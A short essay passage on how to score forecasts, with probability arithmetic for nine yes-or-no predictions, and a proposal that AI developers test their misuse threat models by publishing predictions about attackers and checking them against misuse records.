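Nobody can score such predictions until the event occurs, and then only against that one event. Suppose each of nine predictions has a yes-or-no answer. Someone who tossed a coin for each would get at least six right 25% of the time, while a forecaster with a 70% chance of being right on each would do so 73% of the time. Six correct predictions would therefore be only modest evidence of skill, and weaker evidence still if several predictions rested on the same assumption.

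Developers could check their threat models sooner by predicting events that happen more often. Before releasing a model, a company could publish which step it expects would-be attackers to ask for help with, what share of them will have professional training, and how many will turn to a rival's model after a refusal. It could then check these predictions against its own misuse records within months. After Anthropic published five cases involving trained scientists in September, a company that had predicted mostly novices would have had to revise its list of actors or explain why those cases were exceptional.
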